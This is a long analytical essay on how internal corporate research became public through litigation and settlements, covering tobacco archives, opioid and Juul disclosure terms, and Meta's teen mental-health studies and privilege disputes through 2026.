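In 1996, the FDA, under David Kessler, claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. It cited internal company documents to show that the makers intended nicotine to affect the body. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency this authority, regardless of how strong its evidence was.

Congress gave the FDA authority to regulate tobacco products in June 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The act begins with 49 findings, and the last three cite the 2006 judgment. According to these three, the companies still marketed to young people, had raised their promotional spending after 1998, and had controlled nicotine levels while concealing much of their research. Congress used the documents indirectly here, through Judge Kessler's judgment. The findings impose no duties, and Congress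 had ample other reasons to act, including the number of deaths from smoking.

The act's rules on research have more practical force. Section 904 requires manufacturers to give the FDA all documents developed after 22 June 2009 on the health, toxicological, behavioural or physiological effects of their current or future products. The agency can also demand older research and marketing studies, and neither power depends on a lawsuit. If Reynolds had finished a study of smoke and mouse lungs in 2011, it would have had to send the study to the FDA. But the act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the public might never see the study.

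The act's requirement to hand over internal tobacco research is the broadest in the United States, but the FDA has asked for much less than it allows. When the agency extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016, it said that it generally would not enforce the full requirement as long as companies submitted their documents from 23 June to 31 December 2009, a period of about six months.

### The menthol review

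The 2009 act banned cigarettes with flavours such as cherry and clove but exempted menthol. It required the FDA's scientific advisers to study and report on menthol. The FDA commissioned UCSF researchers to review the industry's documents on menthol, and the advisers considered this review alongside surveys, experiments and sales figures. They concluded in March 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health.

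As in the academic work on menthol, the documents were most useful for showing the companies' intentions, and the health case for a ban needed other evidence. The FDA's own review in 2013 found that menthol probably did not make cigarettes more toxic, but did make it easier to start smoking and harder to stop. In 2022 the agency proposed a ban. Using population models, it estimated that the ban would prevent between 324,000 and 654,000 deaths over 40 years. It also cited research on smokers who quit after Canada banned menthol. The FDA could have proposed the ban without the archive, although it would have known less about why the companies used menthol.

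Cigarette makers had meanwhile sued over the advisers' alleged conflicts of interest. In 2014 a judge barred the FDA from using the advisers' report, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2016. The FDA sent a final version of the ban to the White House in 2023, but the Biden administration postponed a decision. In January 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the planned ban, more than 15 years after Congress asked for the review.

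### Did disclosure reduce smoking?

The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 25.5 per cent in 1994 to 13.7 per cent in 2018. Among high school students, it fell from 34.8 per cent in 1995 to 8.8 per cent in 2017. Carrier, who gives these figures, credits taxes, health warnings, smoke-free rules and the end of most advertising, but writes that nothing had a greater effect than the truth.

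The national figures cannot support that ranking. Smoking was already falling long before the documents came out. About 42 per cent of adults smoked in 1965, and the rate fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year up to 1994 and 0.5 points a year from then to 2018. Measured as a share of the remaining smokers, the decline sped up from about 1.7 per cent a year to 2.6 per cent, but disclosure was only one of several things that changed.

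Price is the most obvious alternative explanation. Just after signing the 1998 agreement, the leading companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, about a fifth of the retail price. Economists commonly estimate that a 10 per cent price rise cuts cigarette sales by 3 to 5 per cent, so this increase alone should have cut them by roughly 6 to 10 per cent. Federal and state taxes later raised prices much further. In Australia, daily smoking fell by about half between 1991 and 2016. Australia had no comparable settlement, though its researchers could read the American documents, but it did have high taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws.

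The files Minnesota obtained strengthened the states' position in the negotiations, and the companies raised prices largely to pay for the settlement. The documents therefore account for some of the effect of higher prices, but probably not most of it, since the companies had already offered $368 billion in 1997, before Minnesota had won the most closely guarded papers.

The best evidence that the documents directly affected the public comes from the "truth" advertisements, which the foundation created by the 1998 agreement began running in 2000. They told teenagers how tobacco companies had deceived people, often using the companies' own words. In 2005, researchers, including some of the foundation's staff, compared areas where the advertisements had reached more or fewer teenagers and estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22 per cent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and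 2002. That estimate is for a campaign that used the documents with a large advertising budget. It does not measure the effect of putting them in an online archive, which few teenagers would have read.

The effect on lawsuits is much easier to see. Smokers had collected nothing before 1994, but Michael Cummings, a professor who has testified in more than 100 trials, told Carrier that they now win about 75 per cent of the time. The archive accounts for only part of that change. In Florida, where smokers have brought thousands of cases, a 2006 ruling lets many of them rely on an earlier jury's findings that the companies had concealed the dangers of smoking. But the documents did give plaintiffs an answer to an argument that juries had usually accepted, that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke.

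### The depository closes

The Minnesota depository closed to the public on 31 August 2021, the day before the companies' duties under Kessler's order ended. By then it occupied a warehouse in St. Paul and held 28,455 boxes and 93 million pages, by Carrier's count. Seven years earlier, Muggli and colleagues had estimated 55 to 60 million pages in about 25,000 boxes. The extra boxes cannot account for so many more pages, so at least one of the page counts must be substantially wrong.

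Most of the documents remain online at UCSF. Carrier expected the paper originals to be destroyed, but *USA v. Philip Morris USA, et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021) records that the Minnesota Historical Society would take many of the materials. That matters for objects that are hard to put online, such as tapes, microfilm and three-dimensional trial exhibits. However, Kessler's order no longer required the companies to post documents from new lawsuits.

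The depository also held about 851 boxes that the public had never seen because the companies claimed privilege over them. Brown & Williamson's papers filled 271 of the boxes. At least 131 could not be matched to any single company or industry body. Judge Paul Friedman, who had taken over the case, considered returning the boxes to the companies, storing them securely at UCSF or having them destroyed.

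In *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set 31 March 2022 as the date for closing the depository. Judge Friedman chose to return the privileged documents to the companies, which had to keep them for at least five years, to 2027. For the files from Judge Fitzpatrick's chambers, Friedman told the staff to put a placeholder in the box wherever a company had withheld a document, so that readers would know something was missing.

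## The 2020s: disclosure terms in the opioid and Juul settlements

State attorneys general began copying the tobacco disclosure terms before Judge Kessler's order expired in September 2021. They were suing Juul Labs, whose e-cigarettes had become popular with teenagers, and companies that had made, sold or promoted prescription opioids, the addictive painkillers behind an epidemic of overdoses. In March 2021, UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened an archive for documents from the opioid cases. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *UCSF and Johns Hopkins University Launch Opioid Industry Documents Archive* (2021) lists emails, sales reports, budgets and audits among the archive's contents.

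As in 1998, the new terms mostly cover documents that a company has already handed over. The biggest change is that a university publishes them, so public access no longer depends on the company maintaining a website.

### McKinsey's consent judgment

The consulting firm McKinsey had advised Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and three other opioid manufacturers. In February 2021 it agreed to pay $573.9 million to settle with 47 states, five territories and the District of Columbia. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assented-to Motion for Entry of Judgment* (2021) contains the terms for that state. Massachusetts put McKinsey's duty to disclose documents in a consent judgment, as Minnesota had done, but the state must normally give McKinsey 30 days to answer a complaint before going to court.

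The judgment covers the unprivileged documents that McKinsey had given any settling state since 2019 about its work for Purdue and its opioid work for Endo, Johnson & Johnson and Mallinckrodt. The states had requested these documents during an investigation. An attorney general can often demand documents before suing, so the states did not need years of discovery like Minnesota's. McKinsey also had to use its best efforts to keep its clients' contractual rights from blocking publication, so the public could read about a drug company's sales strategy even if that company had never agreed to publish anything.

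The term is strictest about trade secrets. It defines them in the ordinary way, as information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, but excludes anything "reflecting opioid sales or promotional strategies, tactics, targeting, or data". Under the 1998 agreement, a company could have withheld a sales analysis simply by continuing to claim it was a trade secret.

McKinsey could black out home addresses, Social Security numbers, personal email addresses and health information protected by privacy laws such as HIPAA. It could not use the exemption for personal information to hide the names of employees, executives or lawyers at McKinsey or its four clients, so a reader could see, for example, which manager proposed a sales campaign.

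For every document it redacts, McKinsey must explain its reasons in a public log. Anyone, including a journalist, can challenge a redaction. A state first decides whether the challenge has enough merit to go ahead. If McKinsey still disagrees, the state and the firm together choose an outsider to decide, and either side can take that decision to court. Seven years after McKinsey finishes handing over the documents, a state can also make it review its remaining trade secret claims.

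The log does not have to list the documents that McKinsey withheld as privileged. The public therefore knows less about what is missing than it does in the tobacco case, where Kessler required the companies to list such documents. McKinsey also has to disclose only a fixed set of documents, whereas the 1998 agreement made the tobacco companies keep adding documents from new lawsuits until 2010.

McKinsey had nine months to produce all the documents. The states could give them to any government, non-profit or academic archive, and could use settlement money to pay for it. The National Association of Attorneys General received $15 million of the total. It could take $7 million for its investigation costs and then repay the states' expenses, which left at most $8 million for an online archive.

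The judgment also requires McKinsey to keep email and instant messages for five years and the final papers from each project for seven. This was a sensible addition after the tobacco cases, in which researchers and courts repeatedly found that files were missing.

In June 2022 the archive released more than 114,000 McKinsey documents dating from 2004 to 2019. According to *New Documents Show McKinsey's Role in Opioid Epidemic* (Kurtzman, 2022), they show the firm helping opioid makers increase sales despite growing public outcry.

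### Mallinckrodt and Purdue: documents from bankrupt companies

While in bankruptcy, Mallinckrodt, a leading maker of generic opioids, agreed to publish its litigation documents. UCSF's *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker* (2022) announced the release of 1.4 million of them in May 2022.

Purdue's collection will be far larger. Purdue promised a public archive at the start of its bankruptcy, but the company and its owners, the Sackler family, reportedly resisted releasing everything. In July 2021, fifteen states dropped their opposition to Purdue's bankruptcy plan in return for the release of about 33 million documents and another $50 million from the family, according to The Week's *Purdue Pharma will release millions of previously hidden documents*. Like Minnesota in 1997, these states got more documents by refusing the first deal.

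The Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2024 because it would have improperly protected the Sacklers from lawsuits, according to ABC News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers*. The Court's objection was unrelated to the documents. A new $7.4 billion settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, nearly five years after the fifteen states made their deal. According to the Associated Press (2026), it requires Purdue to publish about 30 million documents, which UCSF and Johns Hopkins will keep. Cole Schotz's *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named* puts the total at about 100 million pages. A board of 14 members, including representatives of Purdue's creditors, oversees the work.

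Purdue Pharma (2025) confirmed that the Purdue archive will include privileged documents. Minnesota had to fight the tobacco companies for years to get similar documents. But Purdue's agreement is weak evidence of what a financially healthy company would concede. Its plan transfers the business to a new company and liquidates the old one, so Purdue has much less reason to keep its lawyers' advice out of future lawsuits.

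### The two main Juul settlements

North Carolina settled with Juul in June 2021. Six other states (California, Colorado, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Mexico and New York) and the District of Columbia followed in April 2023. The terms below come from the North Carolina Department of Justice's *JUUL Consent Judgment* (2021) and the California Attorney General's *Consent Judgment, People of the State of California v. JUUL Labs, Inc* (2023).

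| | North Carolina, 2021 | Six states and D.C., 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $40 million | $462 million |
| Documents covered | Those created by 14 May 2019 and produced to the state | Those created by 14 September 2019 and produced to any of the states, plus selected later files with earlier information |
| Time for Juul to list its redactions | 12 months | 16 months |
| Host | A public university in North Carolina | One or more public universities or similar research bodies, for at least ten years |
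| Money for the archive | Part of the $40 million | Up to $5 million on top of the $462 million |
| Opening | On or after 1 July 2022 | Within two years of choosing the host |

Both judgments let Juul redact the same seven kinds of information:

- privileged material
- trade secrets, including anything that would help counterfeiters
- confidential tax information
- confidential personal information and personnel files
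- anything the law forbids it to disclose
- anything it cannot disclose without breaking another party's contractual rights
- personal or professional matters unrelated to Juul or e-cigarettes, such as emails about holidays

Juul could not withhold a personnel file that contained information about an employee's role in the conduct at issue. It also could not treat pay, share purchases or the financial details of an acquisition as private, so researchers could find out who stood to profit from higher sales.

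Under the 1998 agreement, a protective order was enough to exempt a document from disclosure, but under both Juul judgments an earlier confidentiality label created no presumption of secrecy. If the states and Juul could not agree on a redaction, a court-appointed special master would make a binding decision, and the two sides would share the cost.

Unlike the McKinsey judgment, neither Juul judgment gives the public a way to challenge a redaction. North Carolina also had to return its unredacted copies to Juul once it had the redacted ones, which makes it harder for the state to reopen a bad decision. The seven governments in the later settlement agreed not to raise new objections to anything Juul had redacted or withheld under the North Carolina deal.

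The 2023 judgment also delays the release of documents from Juul's founders and three other individual defendants. These documents become public 91 days after Juul makes the first five of its eight payments. If Juul pays on schedule, the release will come at the end of August 2027. The judgment sets no other release date if Juul fails to pay.

### UCSF's technical recommendations

A month after the North Carolina settlement, the library that had run the tobacco archive for two decades published advice for lawyers drafting disclosure terms. Glantz, a founder of the archive, urged plaintiffs' lawyers to use it. In *How industry documents are made public matters*, Glantz (2021) warned that vague specifications raise costs, slow publication and let companies withhold important documents.

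The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Technical Recommendations for Preserving Industry Documents Disclosed in Litigation* (2021) recommends three formats for each digital document. The original or "native" file keeps spreadsheet formulas and tracked changes, an image of each page is stable enough for long-term storage, and a PDF is easy to read online. The native file matters most for internal research because readers can use the original spreadsheet to check how the company calculated its results, which they could not do with the page images provided under the 1998 agreement.

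Each file should also come with searchable text and metadata, such as the document's author, recipients, creation date and project name. One metadata field records a digital fingerprint that is the same for identical files, so researchers can filter out exact copies. Another gives the number of the discovery request that led to the document's production.

Office chat needs its own rules. Slack, a workplace messaging service, exports conversations as structured data that most people find hard to read. UCSF recommends keeping the original export anyway, because it records who wrote each message and when, and may preserve the first version of an edited message.

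UCSF wants companies to finish redacting within three months and publish a log. It also wants an independent arbiter, paid by the company, to settle disputes, including challenges from the public. Under its proposal, trade secret claims would expire after three years unless the arbiter renewed them, and the attorney general would keep unredacted copies of everything.

UCSF also estimates that archiving 2.5 million documents, or about 10 million pages, costs about $3 million if the company supplies well-prepared, redacted files. Nearly all of that is an endowment whose income pays to keep the archive running. The total rises to $5.3 million for digital files without redactions, searchable text or good metadata, and to $8.9 million for paper documents.

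The middle estimate of $5.3 million may be much too low. UCSF says screening and redaction cost 35 to 75 cents a page, but then puts the cost for 10 million pages at $350,000 to $750,000, a tenth of what it would be at that price. The estimate must be based on the smaller sum. If the price per page is right, the total would be at least $8 million.

Having the company do the redacting avoids most of this expense, but the log and the independent arbiter then matter a great deal because the company makes the first decision about what is private.

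The states adopted only part of this advice. The 2023 Juul judgment provides money for ten years of hosting, and it requires Juul to replace each withheld document with a sheet giving the document's number and the reason it was withheld. But the judgment's section on the archive does not specify file formats or metadata.

### Delays and missing documents

North Carolina's attorney general announced in 2021 that most of the Juul documents would be public by 1 July 2022. But the judgment set no deadline, requiring only that the state open the archive "on or after" that date. A prompt opening was unlikely because Juul had until 28 June 2022 to submit its last redaction requests, and the state then had up to three months to discuss them.

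By late July 2022, none of the Juul documents had appeared in a public archive. Glantz (2022), in *where are the juul documents*, doubted that disputes over particular redactions could be holding up every document. The archive opened on 31 January 2024 with 50,000 of nearly four million documents, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Announces Launch of JUUL Document Depository* (2024). The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, the official host, had brought in UCSF to publish them. UNC-Chapel Hill describes it as a $1 million project, a third of UCSF's estimate for a smaller collection in ideal condition.

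Most of the delay came before the archivists began. The UCSF Industry Documents Library (2025) reported that they started work in December 2023 and then released an average of 240,000 documents a month. They left the hardest files until last, including those with complicated personal information to redact. Others came from large ZIP files but had reached the library as separate records, and many made little sense until the staff could work out which ones belonged together.

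The library expected the Juul collection to reach about seven million documents, of which roughly two million were still to come in February 2026. Its opioid archive passed four million documents in 2024. By March 2025 it included 1.7 million of an expected 1.9 million documents from the drug makers Teva and Allergan. Publishing Purdue's 30 million documents would take more than ten years at the pace of the North Carolina project, so the archive will need much more staff or automation to finish in a reasonable time.

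Many other documents may never reach the archive. Under its collection policy, the UCSF Industry Documents Library generally cannot accept opioid documents that a protective order, confidentiality agreement or settlement permanently bars from release. It also generally turns down collections that are expensive to process and come without funding. Without a disclosure term in the settlement, an archive usually cannot publish the documents the plaintiffs saw.

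### What researchers have done with the collections

The first peer-reviewed articles based on the opioid archive used only 503 documents, which UCSF held before the archive opened. Two pharmacy students wrote them under Dorie Apollonio, a UCSF professor. Her later students studied how companies marketed opioids to veterans and children, how they used influential doctors, and how pharmacies dispensed the drugs. Her team has since won a five-year federal grant to use the archive to study the regulation of addictive medicines. Ravi Gupta, a physician at Johns Hopkins, has used it to examine how the industry misused science to present opioids as safe and effective.

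Much of this work, like many of the documents, is about marketing. The Juul collection has more about the product itself, including design papers and customer complaint logs, but it also contains social media reports and advertising campaigns.

UCSF researchers obtained some of Juul's laboratory research from the Food and Drug Administration. In 2018, before any state had settled with Juul, they asked the agency for its Juul records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents from federal agencies. The records they received included internal memos and laboratory reports on nicotine chemistry, addiction and toxicology, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Juul Labs Collection*.

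## 2021 to August 2026: internal studies of social media reach the public

The opioid and Juul documents became public because the companies agreed to release them when they settled. Internal research on social media came out before any company had agreed to publish it, first through a leak and then through court filings and trials.

### Frances Haugen's documents

In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Meta (then called Facebook), gave internal documents to Congress and to news organisations. Eight disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission followed. The Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* counts 19 internal studies of teenagers' mental and physical health among the documents. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that the research on Instagram included focus groups, online surveys and diary studies, and showed a clear gap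 between what the company knew and what it said in public.

A 2019 survey asked teenagers who had felt bad in various ways whether the feeling had started on Instagram. Lawyers for six school districts that later sued Meta report the results in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief based on the company's documents. Of the teenagers who had felt unattractive, 41 per cent said the feeling began on Instagram. The figure was 10 per cent for those who had felt sad or depressed and 6 per cent for those who had wanted to kill themselves. Each percentage is a share of the teenagers who reported that feeling, not of all teenagers.

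The survey shows what teenagers believed caused their feelings, but it can't show that they were right. Many people join Instagram at the age when they start to worry about their looks, and the survey had no comparison group of similar teenagers who stayed off it.

Meta made this point itself after the leak, when it released the presentations with annotations that played down their conclusions. This upset the researchers, one of whom wrote that the company was "throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent". Another accepted that Meta had to dispute the claim about cause in public, but asked why the company found it so hard to take responsibility internally for users' bad experiences.

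Haugen could only pass on what she had copied, and most people learned of the studies from press reports. The Shorenstein Center considers that coverage too incomplete to settle how technology affects mental health, and points to outside research, including work at Oxford and UC Irvine, that found little evidence of a link between the two.

### Two courts in California

Discovery in two sets of lawsuits produced far more. The federal multidistrict litigation, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, includes claims by school districts and state attorneys general. Young people's own injury claims also went to a state court in Los Angeles, under Judge Carolyn Kuhl. The main defendants in both are Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube.

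Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs therefore challenge the design of the platforms, including features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Internal research is especially valuable to them because a company can test its own features in ways that outsiders can't. The school districts' brief quotes a statement in one Meta document that the results "cannot be attributed solely to the content of the post".

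In both courts, much of the research came out because the companies asked the judges to throw out the claims before trial, and the plaintiffs had to answer with evidence. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* describes this stage in Los Angeles, where the companies wanted Kuhl to decide the first three test cases without a jury. In the federal case, a judge issued an unsealing order on 30 October 2025. According to Katzenberger's *‘We’re basically pushers’*, the order covered a 5,807-page filing with reports by four experts who had studied the companies' documents. The school districts' brief followed on 21 November.

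Many of the exhibits cited in the brief were still secret when it was unsealed, The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* reported. The public could read a sentence from a slide and the slide's number, but not the rest of the presentation. YouTube complained that a slide released in the litigation gave a "cherry-picked view" of its safety work. The tobacco companies made much the same complaint in Minnesota, but there the public could eventually look for the missing context in the depository.

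Both articles take their title from a chat message in which a Meta researcher told a colleague that Instagram "is a drug" and that "we're basically pushers". The remark is striking, but it is one employee's comment rather than a study's finding.

### Project Mercury

The most important study in the school districts' brief is Project Mercury, an experiment that Meta designed in late 2019 with Nielsen, a research firm. Researchers planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who carried on as usual. They would combine surveys with Meta's usage logs and data from participants' phones to measure well-being, political polarisation, news consumption and everyday social contact. Staff thought the design was much better than that of the published research and described it as "one of our first causal approaches".

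Random selection would allow such a study to provide evidence about cause. In an ordinary survey, heavy users may be more depressed because depressed people spend more time online. If researchers choose at random who quits, those who quit and those who don't should be about equally depressed at the start, so a difference at the end is probably due to quitting.

Meta got as far as pilot tests, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (judging oneself against other people). The slides with these results date from September 2020. The brief's account gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement, so a reader can't tell whether the effect was large or how easily it could have arisen by chance.

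Meta then stopped the project, explaining internally that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased what participants reported. After the brief came out, company spokesman Andy Stone made a similar argument about what he called "expectation effects". Firstpost reports him as saying that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Fast Company quotes him as saying that this "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

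The experiment could not have a placebo, because people know when they have given up Facebook. This is a real weakness, since a person who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it, and may then report that they do. Choosing at random who quits doesn't remove this bias, because only the people who quit have a change to react to.

But the same bias would have affected the month-long experiment that Meta had designed and contracted for. Meta could have tested for it, for example by asking participants at the start what they thought of Facebook and checking whether only those critical of it improved. Stone's description suggests the company had some evidence of this kind. If so, publishing it would have helped Meta's case.

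Some people at Meta also doubted the explanation. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether the company could attribute the whole effect to media coverage. An employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that if the results were bad and leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies, which had known that cigarettes were harmful and kept it secret.

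Later research suggests that the comparison with cigarettes is too strong, at least for the Mercury experiment. In a much larger randomised trial before the 2020 US election, people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. An improvement of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. As in Mercury, participants' expectations may have affected the result. If Mercury's effect was similar, it was small on average, though it could have been larger for some users.

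Mercury is also indirect evidence in lawsuits about teenagers on Instagram, because the result the brief quotes concerns Facebook, covers a single week and does not report teenagers separately.

The brief's most serious accusation is that Meta lied to Congress. In December 2020 the Senate asked whether Facebook could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered no. Mercury does not contradict that answer, because the pilot did not measure a correlation among girls. The answer looks worse beside a 2019 internal document stating that young people "openly attribute their increased level of anxiety and depression to Instagram", though that is not a measured correlation either. The documents better support the complaint that Meta gave the Senate a one-word answer and did not disclose relevant research.

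### Surveys of teenagers' control over their use

The study Meta & Youth Social Emotional Trends (MYST) followed 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. One employee disliked the acronym because it "makes things sound more interesting when/if it leaks". Drafts of the study became the subject of a dispute over legal privilege.

MYST measured attentiveness, which meant using an app on purpose and not out of habit, and capability, which meant feeling able to control one's use. In the early results, 37 per cent of the teenagers reported low attentiveness on Instagram and 28 per cent reported trouble with capability. Parents' supervision had almost no association with either. The school districts' lawyers conclude that parents and family circumstances are not to blame, but the data don't establish that. Parents may supervise a child more closely because the child is already struggling,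 which could hide any benefit from supervision.

MYST's researchers questioned the same teenagers over time, so the full results, unlike the early figures in the brief, might show whether loss of control came before or after other problems.

In the same year, Meta surveyed 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries. Nearly 40 per cent of the teenagers reported low attentiveness on Instagram and 20 per cent reported low capability. Users with low attentiveness reported 20 to 25 per cent more interference with work, school or relationships. These percentages should be precise because the survey was so large, but its size doesn't help show whether Instagram caused the interference. A student may fall behind because of Instagram, or may open Instagram to avoid homework that is already late.

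Meta also surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022. Of those in the United States, 85 per cent thought social media could be addictive, and 81 per cent of clinicians said it made patients' anxiety disorders worse. These opinions are informed, but clinicians mostly see people who are unwell, so the survey is weak evidence about ordinary users.

On one subject, problematic use, a published figure can be compared with the internal ones. The Markup reports the plaintiffs' claim that Meta researchers found "severe" problematic use in 3.1 per cent of Facebook users and "mild" problematic use in 55 per cent. Meta published only the 3.1 per cent and called it an upper bound on problematic use, which Previn Warren, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, calls a lie. Meta could reasonably argue that a mild habit is not a problem worth counting, but the words "upper bound" are harder to defend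 if its own researchers had classed another 55 per cent of users as mild cases. As with Philip Morris's tests of cigarette additives, the internal papers are most useful for showing which of several possible figures the company chose to publish.

### The fight over the lawyers' advice

Judge Yvonne Williams in the District of Columbia and Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in California disagreed about four Meta documents in which researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them. Meta had given the documents to the District in discovery. Between March and August 2025, the District's lawyers told Meta that the documents seemed to contain legal advice, and Meta took them back. The District then had to argue partly from memory.

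The District of Columbia made three arguments against Meta's claim of privilege, and Judge Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected two of them. She did not accept that Meta had lost the privilege by describing the documents poorly in its log, or that it had waived the privilege through public statements, such as an executive's denial in October 2021 that the company commissions research and then hides it. Williams held that a general statement like this does not reveal legal advice, and so does not waive the privilege, and that the researchers' sworn testimony had not revealed any legal advice either.

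The third argument, the crime-fraud exception, succeeded. The District had to show probable cause that Meta had consulted its lawyers for help with wrongdoing and had misused their advice. Williams held that the advice on research met this test, because the exception under District law also covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

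Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. According to Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, she wrote that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. Her second reason was that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues against Williams's reasoning on two grounds. The first is that lawyers routinely tell employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion. Such advice always makes a lawsuit against the company a little harder to win, so treating it as misconduct would remove protection from much ordinary legal work. The second is that her second reason could remove the privilege whenever a plaintiff alleges fraud. Both groups represent companies that would benefit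 from a narrow exception, but their first point is a good one. Williams's original order does not identify any research that Meta destroyed.

A Los Angeles state court reviewed the same documents and also sided with Meta on 15 January, three days after Kang. It held that the privilege covers advice about what to research next, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, as long as the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. Plaintiffs may tell a jury that Meta did not publish a study, but they can't see the legal advice behind that decision.

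Kang relied on comparing drafts, but that remedy does not help if a lawyer persuades researchers not to do a study at all, because there is then no earlier version to hand over. This concern has some basis, since one of the four documents was about efforts to block or redesign research.

State attorneys general tried again to overcome Meta's privilege claims in the federal case. On 18 May, Judge Kang ordered Meta to produce the original version of a disputed set of slides, but he still treated the discussions with lawyers as privileged. His order was under seal for two weeks, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

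### The chat of 7 July 2023

On 25 August 2026, while lawyers for 29 states were questioning Meta witnesses at a trial in Oakland, Gonzalez Rogers overruled Kang and gave the lawyers the full text of a chat among Instagram employees (MLex, 2026). The chat is almost certainly the latest of the four documents in the District's case, because both have the same date and contain advice to get the work "buttoned up".

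Her reasoning was simpler than Williams's. She reasoned that the lawyers had been giving business advice, not legal advice, so the privilege had never covered the redacted passages. Other plaintiffs can use this argument to obtain similar documents without evidence of a crime or fraud, and real legal advice remains protected.

The employees in the chat were preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Their figures showed that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. At least six lawyers edited the slides and removed such figures. They also changed a line saying that teenagers and parents "are worried about social media" so that it said they "care deeply" about it. One employee guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives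 who might have to testify. Another wrote that the aim was to avoid more "facebook files", the Journal's name for its series on Haugen's documents.

Francesco Fogu, a design director who took part in the chat, testified that his team had moved material from the start of the presentation to a later part. He said the meeting with Mosseri led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024. Mosseri said he had never encouraged anyone to bring him less information. The figures measure what teenagers saw but not how it affected them. Only the company has this kind of data, and a lawyer for the states said that nobody had made the figures public before that day.

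The states had already asked Gonzalez Rogers to make Meta recheck all its privilege claims. Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial* reports that they argued it was "logically impossible" for the company to have applied the wrong standard to only one document. Meta settled with the states the day after the jury saw the chat. The two sides can hardly have negotiated a deal of that size overnight, so the chat probably didn't cause the settlement.

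The dispute continued in the remaining federal cases, where the judge ordered Meta on 22 September to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. A month later, newly unredacted papers showed that Meta had set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health, and had rebuffed its own employees' efforts to study the effects on teenagers, Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports.

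### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian, brought the first injury case to reach a jury. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Kaley's lawyers showed the Los Angeles jury documents in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and others described their efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta and YouTube replied that nobody could blame their services for complex mental health problems.

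On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. According to Fortune (2026), it also found that they had acted with malice, which allowed it to add punitive damages. It awarded $6 million in total, made up of $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026).

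As in the tobacco cases, internal research is mainly evidence of what a company knew, which is relevant to negligence and malice. A survey of thousands of teenagers could not show how Instagram affected Kaley, so her lawyers also needed evidence about her own life. Jurors don't publish their reasons, and they also saw documents about business strategy, so nobody can say how much the studies contributed to the verdict.

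Most of the later cases ended without a verdict. The next two young plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district due for trial settled with all four companies. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay 47 states $17 billion. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that by the end of October Meta had settled with two more teenagers, which left Snap as the only defendant in the second Los Angeles trial. Each settlement compensates the plaintiff but also prevents a trial that would probably have made more internal documents public.

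### Where the documents are

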